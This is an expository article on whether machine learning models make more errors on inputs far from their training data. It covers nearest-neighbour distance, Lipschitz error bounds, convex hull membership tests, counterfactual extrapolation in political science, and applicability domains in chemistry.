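# Distance from the training data and test error in machine learning

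## What distance from the training data means and why error might rise with it

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to a set of examples, called the training set. The model's test error is how wrong it is on inputs outside that set, measured as the share it misclassifies when the answer is a category, or the average size of its mistakes when the answer is a number. An input's distance from the training set is, roughly, how little it resembles anything in the set, and researchers have long expected test error to grow with this distance. Warren Sarle, who maintained an early list of frequently asked questions about neural networks (models built from layers of simple numerical units), divided generalization into interpolation, which covers cases "more or less surrounded by nearby training cases", and extrapolation, which covers everything else. Reports that networks extrapolate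 poorly date back to at least 1992, when Barnard and Wessels, and separately Haley and Soloway, published papers on the problem. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, cites both papers first in what he calls a long history of such results.

The expectation stays vague until someone specifies the distance, and there are several to choose from.

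### A small example

Suppose a network predicts the temperature at dawn, on one particular morning, for any spot in a hilly district. It receives two numbers, the spot's position east and north in kilometres. These are the raw input, the data as the model receives them. Fifty weather stations supply the training set. The distance from a new spot x to the training set is then an ordinary distance on the map, measured to the closest station:

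d(x) = the smallest value of ‖x − xᵢ‖ over all training inputs xᵢ

The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a test input to the closest training example. In *Uncertainty Quantification using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction*, Hirschfeld, Swanson and colleagues (2020) define it as a warning signal for models that predict molecular properties. In their experiments, they average the distances to the eight closest training examples, because a single odd neighbour can distort the minimum.

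Unlike locations on a map, most data have no natural measure of distance. One option is to compare the raw inputs. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph of a cat is a list of 3,072 numbers, and many of them change if the whole scene moves one pixel to the left, although the picture still shows the same cat. Chemists often replace the raw input with a descriptor, a hand-designed numerical summary such as a list of the fragments a molecule contains. A third option is to use the learned features (also called an embedding), the numbers a trained network computes for an input, usually read from the layer before the output. In the weather example, one of those numbers might come to track the height of the ground, since height is closely related to temperature. Two hillsides facing each other across a valley could then be three kilometres apart on the map but very close together in the learned features.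 Whether an input is far from the training data therefore depends on the measure. Other measures do not involve a nearest neighbour. One is whether the input falls inside the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points.

### A limit on the error

There is a simple argument for why distance should matter. Write f for the true temperature and g for the model's prediction. Let e be the size of the model's error at the nearest station, and d the distance from that station to the new spot. Assume that the true temperature changes by at most L degrees per kilometre and the prediction by at most M degrees per kilometre. (Mathematicians call L and M Lipschitz constants.) On the way from the station to the new spot, the truth can move by at most L × d and the prediction by at most M × d. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so

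|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e + (L + M) × d

If the error at the station is 0.1 degrees, L = 2 and M = 3, then the error 0.2 kilometres away is at most 0.1 + (2 + 3) × 0.2 = 1.1 degrees. One kilometre away, it is at most 5.1 degrees.

The worst case is pessimistic because a decent model tends to rise where the truth rises. The limit can instead use the maximum rate at which the difference f − g changes, which can never exceed L + M and may be much smaller. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) bases its bound on that rate. If the steepest slopes of the truth and the model are 2 and 3, the rate could be as low as 1 degree per kilometre, and the limit at 0.2 kilometres would drop from 1.1 to 0.3. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the largest training error is 0.1161, the largest gap to the nearest training point is 0.3633, and the rate is 0.1919, so the error stays below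 0.186 everywhere in the region.

Knuth and colleagues wanted a robot to plan its movements with a learned model and stay where that model can be trusted, so they drew balls around the training points and kept the plan inside them. The rate of change of f − g can't be known in advance, because f is unknown. They estimate it by repeatedly sampling many pairs of points, recording the steepest change in error per unit of distance each time, and fitting a statistical distribution to those maxima. The estimate exceeds the true constant only with a chosen probability, and even that guarantee holds strictly only in the limit of very many pairs. The method fails when the measurements are noisy. If two thermometers at the same spot disagree by half a degree, the change is half a degree over zero distance, and no finite constant covers that.

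*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) later refined this limit by using each training point's own error instead of the largest one, so the limit varies from place to place. The inequality holds for every training point, so the closest point does not always give the tightest limit. For example, a station 300 metres away where the model has no error gives a tighter limit than one 200 metres away where the model is off by a full degree.

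All this concerns an upper limit on error, so the error far from the training data can still be tiny. In *Distant generalization by feedforward neural networks*, Rataj (2018) trained small networks to reproduce the brightness of each pixel in a 64-by-64 image, with a large region hidden during training. When the image held only white stripes, the networks continued them across the hidden region. When it held stripes and circles, they filled the same region with what look like random artifacts. The hidden pixels were equally far from the training pixels in both cases, so distance can't explain the difference. Rataj attributes it to the way each unit in such a network responds identically along an infinite line or plane, and so carries whatever it has learned to any distance. This helps if the pattern continues, but hurts when patterns from different parts of the image meet in the hidden region.

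Where L or M is large, the limit is useless even for close inputs. In chemistry, a slight change to a molecule can sharply change its biological activity. Hirschfeld and colleagues point out that these cases, called activity cliffs, violate the smoothness that distance-based signals assume. Classification has jumps by definition. If the question is whether there will be frost, the true answer changes from no to yes at some line on the hillside, and no finite L can describe that jump. M can be large too. In adversarial attacks, someone alters an image imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it, which shows how abruptly a network's output can change over a very short distance.

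Collecting enough examples could in principle keep the limit low everywhere, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives guarantees for a simple distance-based predictor that averages the known answers within a fixed radius of the new input. If the truth changes by at most C per unit of distance, getting the expected error down to ε requires a radius of the order of ε/C and a number of training examples of the order of C^d/ε^(d+2), where d is now the number of dimensions (ignoring noise and logarithmic factors). Halving the permitted error therefore takes about 16 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 4,000 times as many in ten. For 3,072 pixel values, the number is far too large to collect. Networks that classify photographs well must be doing so at distances where a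 smoothness argument on raw pixels guarantees nothing, so the argument is better treated as a reason to study distance, with the rest left to experiment.

### Three claims

"Error rises with distance" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- Within one test set, the inputs farther from the training set are wrong more often.
- Across test sets, the sets that lie farther from the training set have higher error.
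- Changing the distance changes the error: bring the training data closer to an input, or take them farther away, and the model does better or worse on it.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the pattern across test sets. The test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, were brightened in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. Brightness stands in for distance here, but brightening also has other effects, such as washing out detail that any classifier would need. The four accuracies also can't be used to predict which of the brightest images the network will get wrong, since all of them are bright and it still gets more than a third of them right.

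Both the within-set and across-set claims are about correlation. If the stations in the weather example are all on the valley floor, the spots far from any station are the ridges, where temperature also varies more from place to place. Errors would be larger far from the stations, but partly because ridge temperatures are harder to predict. Similarly, a badly scrawled digit is far from the other digits and also hard to read. Adding a few hundred more scrawls to the training set may not help much if people cannot agree which digits they are.

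Testing the causal claim requires keeping the test inputs fixed and changing the training set. *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* describes one such test. The researchers find the main directions along which the molecules' descriptors vary, divide the data into five equal bins along each of the top three, and delete one bin from the training data. They then compare the change in error on the deleted kind of molecule with the change in the model's estimated uncertainty about it. The test molecules stay the same, so their difficulty cannot explain a rise in error. However, deleting a fifth of the data may raise error by itself, so the test also needs a control in which a random fifth is deleted.

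### How to measure the link

The most readable method is to sort the test inputs by distance, split them into equal groups and compute the accuracy in each. Bonnasse-Gahot split handwritten digits into ten groups this way, measuring distance in a network's learned features, and found that accuracy fell as distance grew. The groups show the shape of the relationship, such as whether accuracy declines steadily or drops sharply in the last group.

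When errors are numbers, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces every distance and every error with its rank in the list and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

ρ = cov(rank of distance, rank of error) / (std(rank of distance) × std(rank of error))

A value of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, 0 means no tendency either way, and −1 means that they are reversed. Hirschfeld and colleagues computed it on five molecular datasets for a range of warning signals, including distances. The values varied widely between datasets and were occasionally negative, and they warn that testing on a single dataset could lead to completely wrong conclusions about which signal is best.

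For classifiers, where each answer is right or wrong, logistic regression models the probability p of a correct answer at distance d as log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d. A negative b means that accuracy falls with distance. The formula is mainly useful for comparing predictors, because one can add a second quantity and see whether distance still contributes. Bonnasse-Gahot included both distance and membership of the convex hull, and distance contributed most to the prediction. One can also add the model's confidence, which is the probability a classifier gives to its chosen answer. Confidence is the obvious alternative to distance and usually takes no extra computation to obtain.

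AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong prediction as riskier than a random right one. Suppose a frost model is wrong at three spots, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 kilometres from the nearest station, and right at two, 0.1 and 0.4 kilometres away. The wrong prediction is farther from a station in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right prediction, so using distance as the score gives an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

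AUROC can be misleading when the methods being compared differ in their classifiers as well as their scores. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) note that a method which makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises its AUROC. They prefer a measure based on the risk–coverage curve, namely the error rate among the predictions that remain after the riskiest are discarded, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Extra errors make a classifier score worse on this measure.

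### Trends in averages and single errors

These measures can give very different results on the same data, which matters when reading almost any plot of error against distance. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of the nearer half of its test inputs and 10% of the farther half, a bar chart would show error rising fivefold. But flagging every far input as a mistake would be wrong nine times out of ten, and the AUROC of the near/far split is only about 0.68.

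Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, show the same effect for numerical errors with a simulation in which the warning signal is perfect by design. They drew random errors from normal distributions of known spread and measured how well the spread ranked the errors by size. For ten single errors, the rank correlation was 0.56. When they averaged a hundred errors at each level of spread, it was 1.0. When the spread differed only threefold between the most and least certain cases, which they consider realistic for chemical data, the correlation for single errors fell to 0.31. Single errors are hard to rank because a wide distribution still produces many small ones, even though the average size of an error is about 0.8 times the spread.

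A similar pattern appears with real molecules. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a network on 150,000 molecules to predict logP, a measure of how a substance divides between an oily liquid and water. They used the distance to the ten nearest training molecules in the last layer's features to predict the network's error. When test molecules were grouped into bins of 250, predicted and observed error lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). Across individual molecules, the rank correlation was 0.17, but the expected value would have been only 0.24 even if the predicted spreads of the errors had been exactly right. A low rank correlation is therefore weak evidence against distance unless one knows how high it could have been. Nor is a close fit between binned averages strong evidence that distance can identify individual mistakes. Averages over groups can correlate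 far more strongly than the individuals in them, a phenomenon statisticians call ecological correlation.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or distribution than the training data. An example is a photograph of a frog given to a network that sorts cats from dogs. Much of the research on distance scores tests whether they can recognise such inputs. Error detection is a separate task, in which inputs are ranked by how likely the model is to be wrong on them, without seeing the correct answers.

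Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of all inputs on which that model is correct, and distinguish it from the set of all inputs that come from the training distribution. Changing the network changes the scope but not the training distribution. An input can belong to one set and not the other. For example, a network may correctly label an overly bright image of a cat that falls outside the training distribution, and mislabel an ordinary one that falls within it.

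They tested how much this matters by simulating an ideal detector, which flags every image from a foreign source and no others. They could do this because they knew where each image came from. Across 27 foreign image sets and two network designs, the ideal detector still let errors through. Even when the foreign images showed classes that the network had never seen, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, all of them mistakes on ordinary test images. This share depends on how many foreign images are mixed in, so the 7% figure should not be applied to other settings. For blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

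Jaeger and colleagues object that the "outlier" label is often a matter of taste. For example, a classifier that tells apes from bears might be given a picture of a breed of ape that was absent from its training set. People could disagree about whether the picture is an outlier, but for someone who wants to avoid mistakes, it matters more whether the classifier labels it "ape".

Distance can fail to detect both unfamiliar inputs and errors. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Every dog was both an unfamiliar input and a certain error, because "dog" was not an available answer. They scored the images by Mahalanobis distance in the learned features, which is distance to a mean, rescaled by how much the data vary in each direction. This score separated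 dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features lay among those of the cats.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, who work on systems that find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, repeat the point in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) that out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. They propose to sort warning signals by what they are computed from. A signal computed from the input alone can reveal that the input is unusual. A signal computed from the network's internal features reflects both how strange the input is and how the network has processed it, and an alarm does not distinguish the two. They would therefore judge feature-based signals only by whether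 they catch wrong predictions. Under their scheme, nearest-neighbour distance on raw pixels belongs to a different category from the same distance on learned features, even though the formula is identical.

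## Testing whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data

The convex hull gives an exact form to Sarle's idea of interpolation, which is predicting for cases that training cases more or less surround. With one input variable, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points, and the definition extends to any number of variables. Statisticians commonly say that a model interpolates at inputs inside the hull and extrapolates at inputs outside it. The test gives a yes or no answer that doesn't depend on the units. Recording one variable in metres instead of kilometres cannot move an input into or out of the hull, though it can change which training point is nearest.

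### The linear program

The hull consists of all the weighted averages of the training points. To test an input z against the training inputs x₁ to xₙ, one therefore looks for weights w₁ to wₙ that satisfy three conditions:

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = z

w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

This is a linear program, a problem built from linear equations and inequalities that standard software solves quickly. Linear programs normally also have a quantity to minimise, but this test only checks whether a solution exists. If one does, z is inside the hull.

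Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the hull is a triangle. The point (0.5, 0.5) is inside because the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 produce it. For (1.5, 1.5), the only weights that sum to 1 and produce the point are −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The point is outside because the third condition doesn't allow negative weights. Without that condition, every point in the plane would pass the test.

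When no valid weights exist, there is always a flat boundary with all the training points on one side and the test point on the other. In two dimensions this boundary is a line, and in three it is a plane. For example, the line where the two coordinates sum to 2.5 separates (1.5, 1.5), whose coordinates sum to 3, from the training points, whose sums are 0, 2 and 2. The weights and the boundary can never both exist, so whichever the software finds is a proof that can be checked by arithmetic. The boundary also helps to explain the result by showing that the combination of coordinates is unusual. Each coordinate of (1.5, 1.5) is well within the training range of 0 to 2, so checking one variable at a time would find nothing odd.

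### Hull distance

A small change to the problem gives the distance from the test point to the hull. Instead of requiring the weighted average to equal z, one looks for the weighted average closest to it:

minimise ‖z − (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)‖², with the same conditions on the weights

This is a least-squares problem, and the square root of its minimum is the hull distance. The point of the triangle closest to (1.5, 1.5) is (1, 1), so the hull distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. The nearest training point is 1.58 away. Hull distance can be much smaller than nearest-neighbour distance but never larger, because every training point belongs to the hull.

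| Test point | Inside the hull? | Hull distance | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | yes | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | yes | 0 | 1.13 |
| (2.1, 0) | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | no | 0.71 | 1.58 |

The two middle rows show how the measures can conflict. If the coordinates are positions in kilometres on the map of weather stations, the point (0.8, 0.8) is inside the hull but more than a kilometre from any station, while (2.1, 0) is outside the hull but only 100 metres from a station. Most people would trust the temperature prediction more at the second point.

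### The cost of the test

Constructing the hull to check whether a test point lies inside it is infeasible with many variables, because the hull can have on the order of n^(k/2) flat faces for n points and k variables. That is 10¹⁵ for a thousand points and ten variables. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, made the test practical for political scientists by using the linear program, which never constructs the hull. It has one unknown weight per training point and one equation per variable, plus one for the sum of the weights. King and Zeng report that it finishes in seconds even with very large numbers of variables. They later learned that Michael Kallay had published a related solution in 1986.

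Image collections are more demanding. For CIFAR-10, each test image requires 50,000 weights and 3,073 equations, and there are 10,000 test images. Faster methods avoid solving the problem exactly. One is the Triangle Algorithm, published by Bahman Kalantari in 2014, which works as follows:

1. Start at the training point nearest to z, and call the current position p.
2. Look for a training point that is at least as close to z as it is to p.
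3. If there is one, move p along the straight line towards it, stopping where the line comes closest to z. Then return to step 2.
4. If p comes within a chosen tolerance of z, declare z inside. If step 2 finds no suitable training point, declare z outside.

In the example, the algorithm can start with p at (2, 0) for the test point (1.5, 1.5). The training point (0, 2) is 1.58 from the test point and 2.83 from p, so p moves towards it and stops at (1, 1). All three training points are now closer to p than to the test point. The line halfway between p and the test point therefore separates the test point from the training data, and the algorithm ends after one move.

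For points outside the hull, the final distance from p to z is at most twice the true hull distance. *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos, 2021) compares the Triangle Algorithm with several others, using the same rule for stopping early in each. The Triangle Algorithm took far longer on points barely outside the hull than on points well outside it. The paper also tests all 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, against its 60,000 training images. The two fastest methods took 12 and 13 minutes for the whole test set, whereas computing the exact hull distances took almost nine hours. *DeepHull* (Balestriero, Wang and Baraniuk) instead approximates the hull itself with a neural network of a restricted, convex form.

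### Counterfactuals in political science

King and Zeng were worried about "what if" questions, such as how a country would have fared under a different form of government, rather than about predicting a classifier's errors. A statistical model produces an answer to any such question, however absurd. In a linear model where an extra year of education raises annual income by $1,000, 50 extra years would raise it by $50,000.

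King and Zeng proved a limit on how much two models' predictions can differ. It is like the limit on error in the previous section, with a second model in place of the truth. If both models give about the same prediction at the centre of the data, the maximum difference between their predictions grows in proportion to the distance from the centre. Two models that fit the data equally well can therefore give very different predictions far from it, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. King and Zeng call this model dependence, and they proposed the convex hull as a simple check for it.

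They applied the check to a dataset on state collapse, which described each country in each year by its form of government, trade openness, infant mortality and a few other variables. They changed only the form of government. Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, fell outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 fell inside, since the data contained autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects. When they switched all 1,775 full democracies to autocracies and all 4,039 autocracies to full democracies, only 28.4% of the resulting cases were inside the hull.

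The study could not measure the models' error, because nobody can observe how, for example, an autocratic Canada would have fared in 1996. It shows only that models could disagree on the 71.6% of questions that fall outside the hull.

King and Zeng also knew that points inside the hull can be far from any data, for example when most of the data lie near the boundary and the middle is empty, so they recommended measuring distance as well. Their measure divides the difference between two cases on each variable by that variable's range in the data, then averages the results. Even for the democracies that stayed inside the hull after the switch to autocracy, an average of only 8.4% of the dataset was within a distance of 0.1, which is an average difference of one tenth of each variable's range.

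They also assume that researchers have already removed outliers. In the triangle example, adding a single outlier at (10, 10) to the training data puts (1.5, 1.5) inside the hull, although its nearest training example is still 1.58 away and the model has learned almost nothing new about the area around that point.

### The objection that the test flags too much

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, objected that the check was too strict for many political science datasets. In simulations that had no risk of extrapolation by their definition, the check often warned of it anyway. They called this the n/k problem: the fewer data points relative to the number of variables, the more often the check gives a warning, whether or not there is a risk.

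Sambanis and Michaelides defined extrapolation as predicting for an input that the underlying population could never produce. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that researchers almost never know the population's distribution. By that definition, no input would count as extrapolation if researchers assumed a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every range of values. King and Zeng also reran the simulations and measured the average distance from each point to its closest match in the comparison group. That distance grew with fewer data points and more variables, so in their view the check was right to warn more often. For example, dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals makes ten billion cells, and a thousand observations leave nearly all of them empty.

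Applied to test error, both arguments are partly right. Machine learning researchers usually draw the test set at random from the same source as the training set, which is close to the setting that Sambanis and Michaelides simulated. There, an input outside the hull still comes from the same source as the training data, and the ordinary test error already includes the model's mistakes on such inputs. King and Zeng are right that sparse data leave most inputs far from any example. But their evidence for this is a distance that grows gradually, which supports using the distance at least as much as it supports a yes-or-no test.

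### Error inside and outside the hull on tabular data

A direct comparison of errors on the two sides comes from Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*. They collected 109 public classification datasets whose columns were all numbers. The smallest had 47 rows and the largest 44,819, and the number of columns ranged from 2 to 3,758. They split each dataset into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set once. Each time, they used the linear program to sort the test points into those inside and those outside the hull of the training data. (Their printed formula omits the condition that the weights cannot be negative, but the software routine in their code imposes it by default.)

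They tried three kinds of model: logistic regression, which separates classes with flat boundaries; a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved ones; and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's assignments to a class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class's members that the model finds). A perfect score is 1.

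| Model | F1 on training data | F1 inside the hull | F1 outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three models did worse outside the hull, by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.06. The standard errors of the scores are about 0.01 or less, so these gaps are probably not due to chance. The support vector machine had the widest gap, perhaps because each training point's influence on its predictions fades with distance. The gaps are modest, however. The random forest scored as well outside the hull as logistic regression did inside it.

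Such gaps would not help much in finding individual mistakes. If we treat the F1 scores as accuracies and suppose that half of the test points are outside the hull, a rough estimate is that flagging outside points as likely errors of the support vector machine would give an AUROC of about 0.57, little better than guessing.

Barbiero and colleagues also tried to predict the F1 scores from the model's score on the training data and general characteristics of each dataset, such as how strongly its columns were correlated. Scores outside the hull were lower and harder to predict. For logistic regression, a short formula explained 68% of the variation in scores inside the hull, but an equally complex one explained only 47% outside it. The corresponding figures were 67% and 45% for the support vector machine, and 36% and 28% for the random forest.

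This does not show that being outside the hull causes errors, because points outside the hull also tend to be in sparse regions, where any model has few examples to learn from. Barbiero and colleagues note that a model may predict better for an outside point close to known examples than for an inside point in a sparse region. Their comparison does not separate the effect of being outside the hull from the effect of sparse data. Separating them would require comparing inside and outside points equally far from their nearest training example, or including both measures in one regression, as Bonnasse-Gahot did.

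The mix of datasets may also contribute to the gap. If a dataset has more columns than rows, a new point will almost never fall inside the hull. Such a dataset will usually have a score only for outside points, so the two averages may partly compare different datasets.

Redundant columns have a similar effect. If the triangle example has a third column that is 0 for all three training points, a test point at (0.5, 0.5, 0.001) is outside the hull, even though it is only 0.001 away and the third column may be only measurement noise. This also happens in real data. Barbiero and colleagues estimated the fraction of each dataset's dimensions needed to capture 90% of its variation. Datasets with a lower fraction tended to have a smaller share of test points inside the hull (correlation 0.81).

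The study is also limited because it didn't test any neural networks and because, as it points out, people tend to upload a dataset to a public collection when they already know that some machine learning method works well on it.

### Images

For images, it is hard to find any test points inside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that test points almost never fall inside it with more than about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball: when d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training examples, which is 11 trillion for d = 100. They also tested CIFAR images using randomly selected features from a pretrained network. The share of test images inside the hull fell from 92% with 10 features to 21%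 with 20 and 0% with 30.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, examined full images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 was outside the convex hull of its training set. This remained true after a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its coarse and fine patterns instead of its pixels. For CIFAR-10, it was also true of the features learned by a ResNet, a common type of image network, even in a late layer with only 64 features. This network did not map the test images into the space between training images, so its last step was not interpolation.

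However, the test images were not extremely far from the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 from it in pixel space, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621, and the average distance was about a tenth of the diameter. Two training images were 4,838 apart on average, and the closest pair was 701 apart. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels at random, the test images were much farther from the hull. The paper therefore describes the classification of the original test images as moderate extrapolation.

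Yousefzadeh also computed the smallest change that would bring a test image to the hull, and found that it altered the object in the picture, so the gap between the image and the hull was not just noise. The nearest point on the hull was a blend of a small number of training images, 26 in one case. The nearest single training image could be much farther away than this blend, and it usually differed from the test image in ways that had little to do with the object.

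A further experiment by Yousefzadeh shows why a network's behaviour outside the hull might matter. Three small networks of the same size, trained in different ways, all perfectly separated two classes of training points in a plane. Their boundaries between the classes differed slightly inside the hull, and the shape of the boundary outside it also depended on how the network had been trained, which is the model dependence that worried King and Zeng.

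The paper shows how the distances from the hull are distributed and which images are farthest away, but it doesn't compare the distances of correctly classified and misclassified images. It therefore offers no evidence on whether the network's error rises with distance from the hull.

In 2020, Yousefzadeh and Furong Huang classified more than 98.5% of MNIST test images correctly by computing a separate hull for each digit's training images and choosing the digit with the nearest hull. Filippozzi and colleagues reached 98% with approximate distances, in under ten minutes instead of more than four hours. Hull distances clearly help identify the digit in an image, but these results do not show that images far from the training data as a whole are misclassified more often. The method compares an image's distances to ten hulls, and an image could be far from all ten and still be much closer to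 the right one.

### When almost every input is outside

If all test inputs are outside the hull, the yes-or-no test gives them all the same answer, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Being outside the hull also doesn't mean the model is likely to be wrong. The CIFAR-10 network that Guérin and colleagues tested classified 93.7% of the original test photographs correctly. Rejecting every image outside the pixel hull would catch all of its errors, about 630 among 10,000 images, but would also reject the 9,370 images it classified correctly.

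A few test points inside the hull would be weak evidence about whether being inside affects the error rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test images were inside and the error rate outside was 6%. If being inside made no difference, we would expect six errors among the 100, give or take two or three. If it halved the error rate, we would expect three. A single test set could not reliably distinguish these two cases.

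Reducing the number of dimensions can put many test points inside the hull and many outside it, but the split then depends on an arbitrary choice of how many dimensions to keep. In the features that Balestriero and colleagues used, nearly all CIFAR test images were inside the hull with 10 dimensions and none were with 30, even though the images, the network and any mistakes it would make on them stayed the same. Researchers would therefore have to check a difference in error between inside and outside points at several numbers of dimensions before attributing it to the hull.

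Distance to the hull avoids some of these problems because it still varies when every point is outside. Among the CIFAR-10 test images, it ranges from about 1% of the hull's diameter to about a quarter of it, so it can be used to rank them. Testing whether a network makes more errors on images farther from the hull would require only these distances and a list of the images it misclassified. However, the distance is zero for every point inside the hull, so unlike nearest-neighbour distance, it can't identify which of those points are far from any training data.

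The yes-or-no test works better on tables with a few columns and thousands of rows, where a random test set can have many points both inside and outside the hull. In these tables, a "no" can reveal a combination of values that the training data doesn't surround, such as Canada's wealth with an autocratic government, and the separating plane shows which variables make it unusual. A "yes" is less informative, because the nearest training example may still be far away.

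## Nearest-neighbour distance on raw inputs and hand-made descriptors

Nearest-neighbour distance detects the gaps in the training data that a hull test misses. Chemists have used versions of it for more than twenty years to decide which of a model's predictions to trust. Which inputs count as unfamiliar can depend on how the user scales the variables, how they compare two inputs, how many neighbours they count and what distance cutoff they set.

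### Computing the distance

Suppose a model predicts how many plant species grow at a site from its annual rainfall and mean temperature. Across the training sites, the standard deviation is 300 millimetres for rainfall and 5 degrees for temperature. A new site differs from training site A by 60 millimetres and 5 degrees, and from training site B by 150 millimetres and 0.5 degrees. In the raw units, its Euclidean distance is 60.2 to A and 150.0 to B, so A is much nearer, but only because the rainfall values are larger numbers. The usual remedy is to subtract each variable's training mean and divide by its standard deviation. The differences then become 0.2 and 1 for A, and 0.5 and 0.1 for B, so the distance is 1.02 to A and 0.51 to B, which makes B nearer.

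These are Euclidean (straight-line) distances. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it doesn't depend on their overall scale. A photograph and a copy with every pixel value halved are at cosine distance zero, though their Euclidean distance may be large.

Molecules usually need a different measure. A molecular fingerprint is a long row of zeros and ones, often 2,048 of them, in which each one marks the presence of some structural fragment. Tanimoto similarity compares two fingerprints by the fragments they share:

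T(A, B) = fragments present in both / fragments present in at least one

If molecule A has fragments 1, 4, 7 and 9, and molecule B has fragments 1, 4, 7, 12 and 15, they share three of the six fragments found in either molecule. Their Tanimoto similarity is therefore 0.5, and their Tanimoto distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Fragments that both molecules lack don't count. A and B differ in three fragments, so their Euclidean distance is √3. Two much larger molecules that share 47 of 50 fragments also differ in three, so their Euclidean distance is the same, but their Tanimoto similarity is 0.94.

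The next choice is whether to use the distance to the single closest training example or the average distance to several, such as the nearest five or eight. A threshold then determines which inputs count as close to the training data. In chemistry, the region within this threshold is called the applicability domain, where a model's predictions are supposed to be reliable.

Reasonable thresholds on different distance measures can flag quite different molecules as unusual. Wen, Cai and Li (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR*, applied two rules to models that predict how a molecule smells. One rule accepts a molecule if its highest Tanimoto similarity to any training molecule is at least 0.5. The other accepts it if its Euclidean distance to the nearest training molecule, measured on numerical descriptors, is below the 95th percentile of distances in the training set. The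 Tanimoto rule accepted 81.9% of the test molecules and the Euclidean rule 94.6%. The rules agreed on 78.7% of the molecules, and two unrelated rules with the same acceptance rates would agree on about 78.5% by chance. Wen and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the boundaries are reliable, but on this evidence, a molecule that is unusual by one measure is hardly more likely than any other to be unusual by the other. The study doesn't compare the models' errors on accepted and rejected molecules, so it doesn't show which rule is better.

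### Weighting the variables by importance

Standard scaling makes every variable count equally in the distance, even those the model hardly uses. If the plant model relies on rainfall ten times as heavily as on temperature, we could multiply the scaled rainfall by ten. The distance to site A is then 2.24 and the distance to site B is 5.0, so A is nearest again.

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, built this idea into a dissimilarity index for environmental maps. Such maps often cover whole continents, while the field samples behind them come from a few well-studied regions. The index takes four steps:

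1. Scale each variable by its mean and standard deviation in the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance to the model, for example the rise in the model's squared error when its values are randomly shuffled.
3. Find the Euclidean distance from the new location to the nearest training location, in these weighted variables rather than on the map.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training locations.

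In one example, the nearest training point is 114.05 away and the average distance between training points is 124.1, so the index is 0.92. The index is 0 when some training location has identical conditions, and above 1 when the new location is farther from its nearest training point than training points are from each other on average.

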